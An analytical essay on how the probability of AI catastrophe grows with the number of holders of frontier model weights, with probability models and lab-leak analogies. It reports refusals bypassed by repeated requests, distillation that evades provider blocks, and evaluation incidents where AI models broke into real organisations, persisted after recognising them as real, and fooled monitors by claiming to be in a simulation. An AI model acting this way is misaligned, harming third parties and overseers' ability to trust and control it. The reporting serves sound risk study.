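# How catastrophic AI risk scales with the number of actors holding frontier weights

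## Who holds frontier AI weights and how the number grows

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training it on text and other data. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Only a few companies have the weights of the most capable models, but a growing number of companies, states and other groups have weights for models nearly as capable. Governments have to decide whether developers may publish weights, how well developers must protect them from theft, and how many competitors to welcome. Each decision depends on a view of how the chance of an AI catastrophe changes with the number of actors who have the weights.

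### What a holder can do that a user cannot

Nearly everyone who works with a frontier model sends requests through an app or an application programming interface (API) to the developer's computers, which run the model and return only the answer. This lets the developer log requests, flag dangerous ones with smaller programs called classifiers, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model when someone finds a way around its protections.

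A developer's access controls don't bind a holder, which has its own copy of the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Monitoring, classifiers and account bans depend on controlling access, so they stop working once an outsider has the file. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, stays with the weights, but a holder can often undo it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone may download. The model declined some hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

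A holder can also retrain the model for its own purposes, or copy the weights and pass them on. Copying matters most for counting holders, because developers can't recall copies. Holding the weights also has ordinary benefits. A firm can keep its data in house and use a model that no supplier can change or withdraw, and some safety research is possible only with the weights.

### Hazard, holder-years and catastrophe

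A holder's hazard is the chance per year that it causes a catastrophe, whether on purpose or by mistake. Exposure is measured in holder-years, where one holder-year is one holder having the weights for one year. Three companies that keep a model to themselves for two years accumulate six holder-years. If one of them then publishes the weights and fifty groups run the model for two years, those groups add a hundred more. Hazard varies with a holder's caution and intent, so the same number of holder-years can carry different amounts of risk.

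California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a legal threshold for catastrophe. It concerns incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to losses above $1 billion. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which the model evades its developer's or user's control, engages in certain cyberattacks or serious crimes, or gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. National Law Review noted that some duties under the Act were already in effect in 2026.

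This threshold is low compared with the events that many writers on AI risk have in mind, such as the death of a large part of humanity. Two people who both put a holder's hazard at one per cent a year may therefore disagree completely about the danger, if one means a billion-dollar cyberattack and the other means extinction. Because the definition uses the words "materially contributes", a holder's copy need only have played a substantial part in the harm, alongside whatever else the attackers had.

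### Why weights need computing power

Anyone who steals or downloads a frontier model's weights also needs hardware that can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they take up three terabytes. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the weights alone would take about 38 of them. Companies usually buy these chips in servers of eight, which are too small for many frontier models, according to *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post on AI hardware. A large reasoning model spread over many small servers produces text much more slowly, and adding more of the same servers does not fix this. Nvidia's first system that was large enough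 was the GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip rack.

An effective holder has the hardware and skill to use the weights at a dangerous scale. There are fewer effective holders than holders, though perhaps not many fewer, because hardware can be rented. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies and other businesses.

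The amount of hardware an actor needs depends on the harm. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack on a corporate network, a run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), at about $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real attack would cost more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A person with a credit card can be an effective holder for harm of that size. An operation that needs thousands of copies of a model running day and night still requires something like a data centre, which rules out most holders.

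### Four ways to gain a holder

The most direct way for a company to obtain frontier weights is to train a frontier model itself. This is still expensive, but latecomers need less money than the pioneers did. Epoch AI's table of models gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 computing operations for training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Some newcomers are unexpected. Gul (2026) recounts in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

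Theft adds holders faster than training does. A thief who copies the weights gets the model's full capability the same day, without paying to train it. Because the thief may tell nobody, any count of holders is a minimum.

Publishing a model's weights adds more holders at once than any other route, because anyone with an internet connection and enough storage can then download them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported, of an earlier Moonshot release, that companies and governments can customise such a model and run it on their own systems. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

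The remaining route is distillation. The distiller sends a stronger model a great many requests, records the answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning steps, and then trains its own model to produce the same kind of output. The distiller, previously only a user, now holds a model with different weights and possibly a different size and design. The original weights never leave the developer's servers, so locks, vaults and background checks on staff do not prevent distillation.

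On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these six firms had drawn billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms evaded regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another pathway when a provider blocked them. According to the agencies, this significantly shortened the firms' development time and lowered their training costs.

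The agencies go further and call distillation the critical core of the six firms' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how hard the firms tried than of how much their models gained. The advisory states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. Data gathered in that time can only have shaped the last stages of training, on top of a large model that Moonshot already had. Distillation can help a strong developer close a gap, but it is much less useful to a group that has no model, chips or engineers of its own.

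Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. Yet K3 had beaten Fable 5 in a test of web-page coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense if American developers' safeguards block dangerous answers, since a student model cannot learn from answers it never receives. Moonshot may equally have put less effort into hacking skills. In either case, K3 helped with attacks without objecting, so its low score is not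 evidence of effective safeguards.

### How many holders there are, and how far behind

The count depends on how broadly one defines the frontier. Gul sees Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing at the very front. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the five largest frontier developers by computing power, adding Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to those three. Elsewhere Epoch AI refers to China's "six leading AI firms", which brings the total to eleven. Gul also lists companies with their own model families, seven of them American and about fifteen Chinese. As of December 2026, a fair count is three developers at the front, about eleven at or near it, and twenty or more in the field.

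A count based on the legal definition of a frontier model would leave out holders of some very capable models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), and Epoch AI estimates that neither GPT-5 nor Kimi K2.5 reaches that figure. Cloud companies also complicate the count, because some run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers under contract, which places closed weights in data centres that the developer does not own.

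Counting holders is pointless once weights are published, so the useful figure is how long the public waits to get what the leaders have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), gives the newest measurement. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out. The best open-weight model's gap grows by a day each day, then shrinks when someone publishes a better one.

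Other groups found longer delays than Raschka did. The table compares Raschka's result with those of AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI (including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and Mozilla (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
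| Barry | 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | About 8 months |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the tests. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks. CAISI, which used two sets of problems that outsiders had not seen, found the longest delay. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Raschka's 93 days for this gives about six months, close to what Epoch AI found for hacking. Counting developers' unreleased models would lengthen all these delays. A reasonable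 estimate is three months for general ability as public tests measure it and about six for hacking, the ability in the table most directly relevant to catastrophe.

Because of the delay, the number of holders differs by level of capability and changes over time. A new ability begins with one company. Within months two or three rivals have it, and after about half a year, if open releases continue at their present pace, anyone can download a model that has it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches models small enough for consumer hardware within a year. At that point nearly everyone who holds the weights can also run them.

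### The question in exact form

Let n be the number of effective holders of weights at some dangerous level of capability, and let P(n) be the chance of at least one catastrophe over a fixed period, say ten years. As n rises, P(n) could rise in proportion, level off, jump when one particular holder arrives, or fall. If it rises in proportion, P(2n) is twice P(n), which can hold only while the chances are small, since no probability exceeds one. If it levels off, each further holder adds less risk than the one before. If it jumps, P(n) hardly changes until a particular holder with a very high hazard gets the weights, and the identity of the holders then matters more than their number. P(n) could fall if an extra holder deters the others or strengthens the defence by more than it adds in danger. Because a new holder can change the hazards of existing holders, its own hazard is not enough to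 determine how P(n) changes.

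## Adding up the risk when holders are alike

The simplest way to work out P(n) is to leave such effects aside. Suppose every effective holder has the same hazard, p, and nothing one holder does changes what another does. Each holder then gets through a year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. For n holders to get through T years, that has to happen nT times in a row, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

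P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The exponent nT is the number of holder-years. The table gives the risk over ten years for two hazards, next to the figure from simply multiplying 1 per cent by the number of holder-years.

| Holders | Holder-years | Multiplying (1% a year) | Formula (1% a year) | Formula (0.01% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 39% | 0.5% |
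| 10 | 100 | 100% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 200 | 200% | 87% | 2.0% |

Multiplying n, p and T approximates the risk well when npT is small. The product overstates the risk by about 5% when npT is 0.1 and by about 25% when it is 0.5. When npT is 2, the product is an impossible probability. The actual risk rises more slowly than npT because a second catastrophe adds nothing to the chance of at least one.

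At the lower hazard, the risk stays proportional to the number of holders all the way down the table, so someone who thinks holders are very safe should expect twice as many to mean twice the risk. At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, the ten-year risk is 65 per cent for one holder and 88 per cent for two, so the second holder adds 23 percentage points rather than doubling the risk. The risk levels off only where catastrophe is already likely, and even there every extra holder-year removes the same fraction, p, of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe. To keep the ten-year risk from twenty holders down to 1 per cent, each would need a hazard of about 0.005 per cent a year, or one in 20,000.

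Because only the number of holder-years matters, keeping any one holder from the weights for a year removes one holder-year. With five holders over ten years, each with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, that lowers the total risk by about 0.6 of a percentage point. A six-month delay before fifty groups can download a model removes 25 holder-years, the same as keeping one holder out for 25 years. This calculation assumes a fixed end date. If holders keep the weights indefinitely and their hazard never falls, a delay only postpones the same risk. It lowers the total if the hazard drops during the delay, for instance because defences improve.

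### Sotos's model of civilisations

The physician Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to ask how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. He calls the number of people, groups or states with the means to do so E, and the yearly probability that any one of them uses those means P. The chance that the civilisation survives y years is then

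C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime. For small P it is about 0.7/(EP), so a thousand entities with a one-in-a-million hazard are as dangerous as one entity with a one-in-a-thousand hazard. Five holders at 1 per cent a year give a median of about 14 years. The risk reaches 5 per cent after about a thirteenth of the median, or one year in this case.

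Sotos put E at about 2 in 2018, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median lifetime of a thousand years for civilisation then requires each to have a yearly hazard of no more than 0.035 per cent. He expected biotechnology to raise E enormously. To estimate roughly how many people had the relevant skills, he searched a database of medical papers and found nearly 180,000 author names with five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If only 10,000 people could end civilisation, and each had a yearly hazard of one in ten million, the cumulative risk would reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

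Several of his assumptions carry over well to AI weights. He counts only entities that can both make and deliver a weapon, much as an effective holder needs hardware and skill as well as the file. P covers every reason for a disaster, from hatred to ineptitude, and better defences count as a reduction in E. He also allows machines to count as entities.

Other assumptions in Sotos's model fit AI badly. His main model keeps E constant, but the number of AI holders is rising quickly. In his own extension, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190 if E grows by 1 per cent a year. If five holders double in number every year, the same extension cuts the median from 14 years to a little over three. He also assumes that every attempt succeeds and that nobody learns from near misses, which makes the model too pessimistic. He gives every entity the same P, although real holders differ, sometimes greatly.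 His assumption that entities act independently matters most when the holders all have copies of the same weights.

### Accident rates in virus laboratories

Nobody has measured the hazard for AI holders, because no holder has yet caused a catastrophe. Biologists faced a similar problem when virologists began altering bird flu to spread through the air between mammals, and they tried to estimate the hazard from records of smaller accidents.

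Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that recorded four infections of staff in high-containment laboratories between 2004 and 2010 that went undetected or unreported at the time. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. At that rate, the formula for holders gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape if ten laboratories do the work for ten years. Ten laboratories may be too few, since *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* gives 14 working on altered viruses with pandemic potential as of 2017, which would raise the chance to 24 per cent.

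Klotz and Sylvester also worked out a worst case. A government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas implied an escape rate of 2.4 per cent a year, which gives a 91 per cent chance of at least one escape over the same hundred laboratory-years. They multiplied this by a 30 per cent chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic and arrived at 27 per cent. That counts at most one escape, but a hundred laboratory-years would produce more than two on average, each with its own 30 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. The combined hazard is 0.72 per cent per laboratory-year, which gives 51 per cent in the formula. On their own assumptions, the worst-case risk is therefore nearly twice what they reported.

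The public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby made a similar estimate. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of this kind of work, they put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, which comes to between 1 and 10 per cent over a hundred laboratory-years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* started from a different estimate, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, that accidents in American research have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four because the United States does perhaps a quarter of the research, for a worldwide total of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. Multiplying like this is sound at such low probabilities, but it assumes that laboratories elsewhere are exactly as careful as American ones.

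Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did some of the disputed experiments, thought all such estimates far too high. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he noted that none of the infections in the CDC report involved viruses. From that he derived a rate below one in 70,000 per worker per year, then divided it by ten to account for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and rule that staff handle animals in pairs. He reduced it again for vaccination and antiviral drugs, which gave less than one infection in a million years for a laboratory with ten workers. He then cut the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on by a factor of a hundred for vaccination and drugs, and by another hundred for quarantine. His final figure was less than one infection with onward spread every 33 billion years. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of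 Risk and Elapsed Time*, compared only the infection rates and found that Fouchier's was one in a million per laboratory-year and the other side's was one in 500, a two-thousandfold difference.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, first objected to the starting rate. Even with no events observed in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, or about 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year. They also cited an American research institute where staff caught three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year. They wrote that no data supported the factor of ten for safety measures or the factor of a hundred for quarantine, and that drugs and vaccines together probably cut infectiousness by a factor of five to eight.

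Their most damaging point was that the precautions can fail together. In three recent accidents at the CDC, staff had taken dangerous material out of the secure laboratory because they wrongly thought it was harmless. Once that happens, the airtight cabinets, the trained and vaccinated staff and the quarantine rules all become useless. Fouchier had multiplied his safety factors as if each failed independently of the others. His figure of 33 billion years comes mostly from that multiplication and deserves little weight. The 0.2 per cent figure is crude, and a well-run flu laboratory may do considerably better, but it is based on actual infections.

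Uncertainty about a rate that all holders share changes the shape of the risk curve as well as its height. Suppose Klotz's rate and Fouchier's infection rate are equally likely to be right, and the right one applies to every laboratory. The chance of at least one escape over ten years is then about 9 per cent for ten laboratories, 43 per cent for a hundred and 50 per cent for a thousand. It levels off at 50 per cent because, if Fouchier is right, an escape is very unlikely even with a thousand laboratories. Using the average of the two rates would instead give 63 per cent for a hundred laboratories and almost 100 per cent for a thousand. Sotos wrote that any spread around an average P makes survival less likely. That is true when some entities are more dangerous than others, but not when they all share the same unknown P.

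### Copies of one model have the same flaws

With copies of an AI model, the shared unknown is the model itself. If training has left it with a hidden tendency to behave dangerously in some unusual situation, every copy has that tendency. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is flawed in this way and that, if it is, each holder has a 50 per cent chance of setting the flaw off. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is

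P(n) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^n)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a catastrophic flaw, and each holder of a flawed model separately has a 50 per cent chance of setting it off. The risk of catastrophe is then 5 per cent with one holder, 7.5 per cent with two and 9.7 per cent with five, and it never passes 10 per cent however many people have the weights. If each holder instead carried an independent 5 per cent risk, the total would reach 23 per cent with five holders and 64 per cent with twenty. Under the shared flaw, the second holder adds less risk than the first because it matters only if the first did not set off the flaw, and in that case the chance that the model is flawed falls from 10 per cent to about 5. If the risks were independent, the first holder's experience would not change the estimate of the second's risk.

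The ceiling applies only to copies of the same model. A company that trains its own model may introduce a new flaw, so the risk from five companies with separate models is again 23 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for five copies of one model. On this reasoning, a rival laboratory with its own model adds more risk of a hidden flaw than another copy of an existing model does. A firm that distils someone else's model falls in between, since it may inherit some flaws and add others. The same may be true of a holder that retrains its copy.

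Replacing models also raises the ceiling on the risk. If every holder moves to the same new model each year for ten years, and each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of a flaw, the risk over the decade is 40 per cent with one holder and 64 per cent with five. The ceiling is 65 per cent, the chance that at least one of the ten models is flawed.

### The beta-factor method

A nuclear power station may have two backup pumps in case one breaks, but both may come from the same faulty batch or stand in the same flooded room. Karl Fleming, an American engineer, proposed the beta-factor method for such shared failures in the 1970s. It splits each component's chance of failure, p, into a share β from causes that disable all the components at once and a share 1 − β from causes that affect each component separately. Engineers estimate β from maintenance records, as the fraction of failures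 that came from a shared cause.

If two pumps each have a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed and fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 per cent. If 10 per cent of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both (β = 10 per cent), the chance is about 0.11 per cent, eleven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

For AI holders the effect runs the other way. A power station loses its cooling only if both pumps fail, whereas one holder is enough for a catastrophe. When holders fail together, fewer separate chances of disaster remain, so the risk of at least one goes down. Over T years it is

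P(n) = 1 − [(1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^n]^T

The next table gives the result for a hazard of 1 per cent a year over ten years.

| Share of hazard from common causes (β) | 1 holder | 5 holders | 20 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 37% | 84% |
| 50% | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A modest β, the share of the hazard that comes from common causes, barely reduces the total risk. Even when β is 90 per cent, twenty holders are two and a half times as dangerous as one, because the independent part of the hazard adds up with each holder. The number of holders stops mattering only when every cause is common.

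Beta probably differs widely between kinds of catastrophe. It should be close to 1 for a flaw in the weights among holders of the same model, and close to 0 for a holder's decision to build a weapon, since people make such decisions separately. Competition also links holders when one company cuts its testing short because a rival has. The method also leaves out severity. If every copy fails at the same moment, the damage may be far greater than if only one does, and no working copies remain to help with the response.

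### Whether separately built models fail together

The case for a high β is weaker when companies train their own models. How much weaker depends on whether these models make the same mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which cause accurate models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Errors on test questions are also very different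 from catastrophic behaviour.

A series of security incidents in 2026 is more relevant. Developers test a new model's hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of such a test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were working in test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that checks models for several developers. They were instructed that they had no internet access, but a configuration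 error had given them access.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the name of the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

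Other developers had the same trouble. In August, Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters that a Meta model had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test run by Irregular, which called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI also had a case with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face one. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the fictional target's name matched a real web address. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case, used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and stopped once it identified the companies as real.

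Four competing developers had the same kind of accident within a few months. If each had had an independent 10 per cent chance of one, the chance of all four having one would have been one in 10,000. None had copied another's weights, but all four shared a contractor, so counting separate models would have overstated how independent they were.

Sources disagree about how many accidents these disclosures describe. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them to a single test scenario and maintains that they are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident. Counting the faulty test environments as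 one cause suits an estimate of how often new causes of failure appear, while an estimate of total harm has to include every organisation that a model broke into.

The wrong configuration gave the models a way out, but it doesn't explain why they attacked what they found. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it decided that the models had also reasoned with bias, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Irregular reports that different models mistook the same real website for part of the exercise. Today's models may therefore share a tendency to treat the outside world as a simulation, a flaw that no contractor could repair.

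Anthropic's experiments also give a rough idea of how often a shared flaw appears. When the company re-ran the research model from points in its transcript, most runs continued the attack, so the original run may have stopped by luck. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. Outside such situations the behaviour is rare. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

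Even rare flaws are likely to appear when a holder runs a model very often. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 runs has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 runs and is almost certain to appear in 100,000. One large developer will therefore trigger many of its model's flaws by itself, and a second holder running the same model in the same way adds little risk. Further holders add more risk when they run it under conditions the developer never tried, or without the developer's protections. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Separate monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because, like the model, they would have treated the run as a simulation, based on the model's claim that it was in one.

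When holders share a flaw, a single repair can sometimes fix it for all of them. The wrong configuration went unnoticed from January to July, while one model after another was tested. Once Anthropic had found it, Irregular notified the affected developers within days and corrected the environments for all of them. It could do this because it had a short list of customers and controlled the test environments itself. A developer that has published flawed weights has no short list of holders and does not control their copies.

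## When one reckless holder accounts for most of the risk

Real holders are unlikely to share one hazard. A company with a security team and outside testers should be less dangerous than a group that strips out a model's refusals so that it can attack its enemies, and even the large developers differ in how carefully they test. If each holder i has its own yearly hazard pᵢ, and the holders act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

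P = 1 − [(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]^T

When the risk is small, it is close to T times the sum of the hazards. That sum may come from many similar holders or almost entirely from one.

### One outlier among ten

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, extends his earlier model to unequal hazards. He picks one hazard as a reference and counts an entity with k times that hazard as k entities. This approximation is off by about 5 per cent for an entity with a hazard of 10 per cent a year, and he does not use it for much more dangerous entities.

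Suppose nine careful holders each have a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and a tenth, reckless one has a hazard of 5 per cent. The hazards add up to 5.9 per cent a year, and the reckless holder accounts for 85 per cent of that. The total is the same as for 59 careful holders, because the reckless one has 50 times the hazard of each of the others. In general, if one of n holders has k times the hazard of each of the others, it accounts for k/(k + n − 1) of the total.

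| Holders | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine careful, one reckless | 5.9% | 45% |
| Eighteen careful, one reckless | 6.7% | 50% |
| The reckless holder alone | 5.0% | 40% |
| Nine careful, one half as reckless | 3.4% | 29% |
| Nine careful, none reckless | 0.9% | 9% |

Removing the reckless holder lowers the annual risk by five percentage points, while doubling the number of careful holders raises it by less than one. Halving the reckless holder's hazard reduces the risk more than taking the weights from all nine careful holders. A limit that excluded one of the ten holders without regard to who they are would have a one in ten chance of excluding the reckless one.

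In a more extreme example, Sotos counts 2,755 people and families with at least $1 billion, a possible cost of making a microbe that could end civilisation. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the median lifetime of civilisation would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 per cent chance per year, the median would be 4.2 years. The other 2,754 together would shorten it by only about 26 days.

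A large enough group can still pose more risk than one reckless holder. A hundred thousand people, each with a one-in-a-million hazard, have a combined hazard of 10 per cent a year, twice that of the reckless holder in the table. Sotos uses this point to argue that a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would add little to the danger from biotechnology. He gives it a hazard of 5 per cent a year, equal to that of 50,000 people at one in a million, and expects that many people to have the means to end civilisation before such an AI exists. His conclusion depends on that number. With the 3,000 biologists in his main example, each at one in a million, the same AI would cut civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13.

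### When the largest hazard rivals all the others together

How often one holder accounts for most of the risk depends on how hazards vary among everyone who might get the weights. Height varies little from person to person, so the tallest of a hundred adults accounts for barely more than a hundredth of their combined height. Wealth varies far more, and a billionaire grouped with 99 ordinary people owns nearly everything the group has. Statisticians call a distribution with such extreme cases heavy-tailed.

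The standard example is a power law, in which the share of cases above a value x falls in proportion to x^(−a). A smaller a, called the tail exponent, means more extreme cases. When x rises tenfold, the share of cases above it falls by a factor of 100 if a is 2, but only by a factor of about 3 if a is 0.5. Sotos's figures for the very rich roughly follow a power law. Of his 2,755 people and families with at least $1 billion, 228 have at least $10 billion and two dozen have at least $50 billion. The exponent is therefore about 1.1 between the lower two levels and 1.4 between the upper two.

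If holders' hazards follow a power law with exponent a, the largest of n hazards is typically about n^(1/a) times the smallest possible one. If a is above 1, the total grows roughly in proportion to n while the largest hazard grows more slowly, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero. If a is below 1, the largest hazard grows faster than n and the total grows with it, so its share does not shrink towards zero. When a is 0.5, having ten times as many holders makes the largest hazard about a hundred times as high.

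*The influence of the maximum term* (Darling, 1952) studies how the sum compares with the largest value when the exponent, a, is below 1. The ratio of the two varies from sample to sample however large n becomes, but it has a stable average. *On the Rate of Convergence of the Sum of the Sample Extremes* (Mijnheer, 1988) uses Darling's result to show that this average is 1/(1 − a). With an exponent of 0.5, the sum is on average twice the largest value, so all the other holders together add about as much hazard as the worst one. At 0.2 they add only a quarter as much, and at 0.9 they add nine times as much. The formula applies in the limit of very many holders, but it is a fair guide for small groups too. For an exact power law with an exponent of 0.5, the average ratio is 2n/(n + 1), which is about 1.8 for ten holders.

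Darling's result requires values with no upper limit, but a yearly hazard cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the exponent is 0.5 and the lowest possible hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, a group of ten holders would include at least one hazard above 100 per cent about 27 per cent of the time. If the lowest possible hazard is one in a million, this happens in only 1 per cent of groups of ten but in 63 per cent of groups of a thousand. Once the worst holder is near the limit, adding holders raises the total but can barely raise the maximum, so the worst holder's share falls. The formula therefore suits a few dozen holders of closed weights better than the thousands who may download published ones. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI holders, and the power laws that researchers use to model attackers may not apply to companies.

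### Expected risk and realised risk

How much risk an unknown newcomer adds is a separate matter from how risk is spread among the holders that already exist, and it is easy to confuse the two. Suppose each new holder has a 5 per cent chance of being reckless, with a hazard of 5 per cent a year, and is otherwise careful, with a hazard of 0.1 per cent. Before anyone knows which kind it is, its expected hazard is

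0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.345% a year

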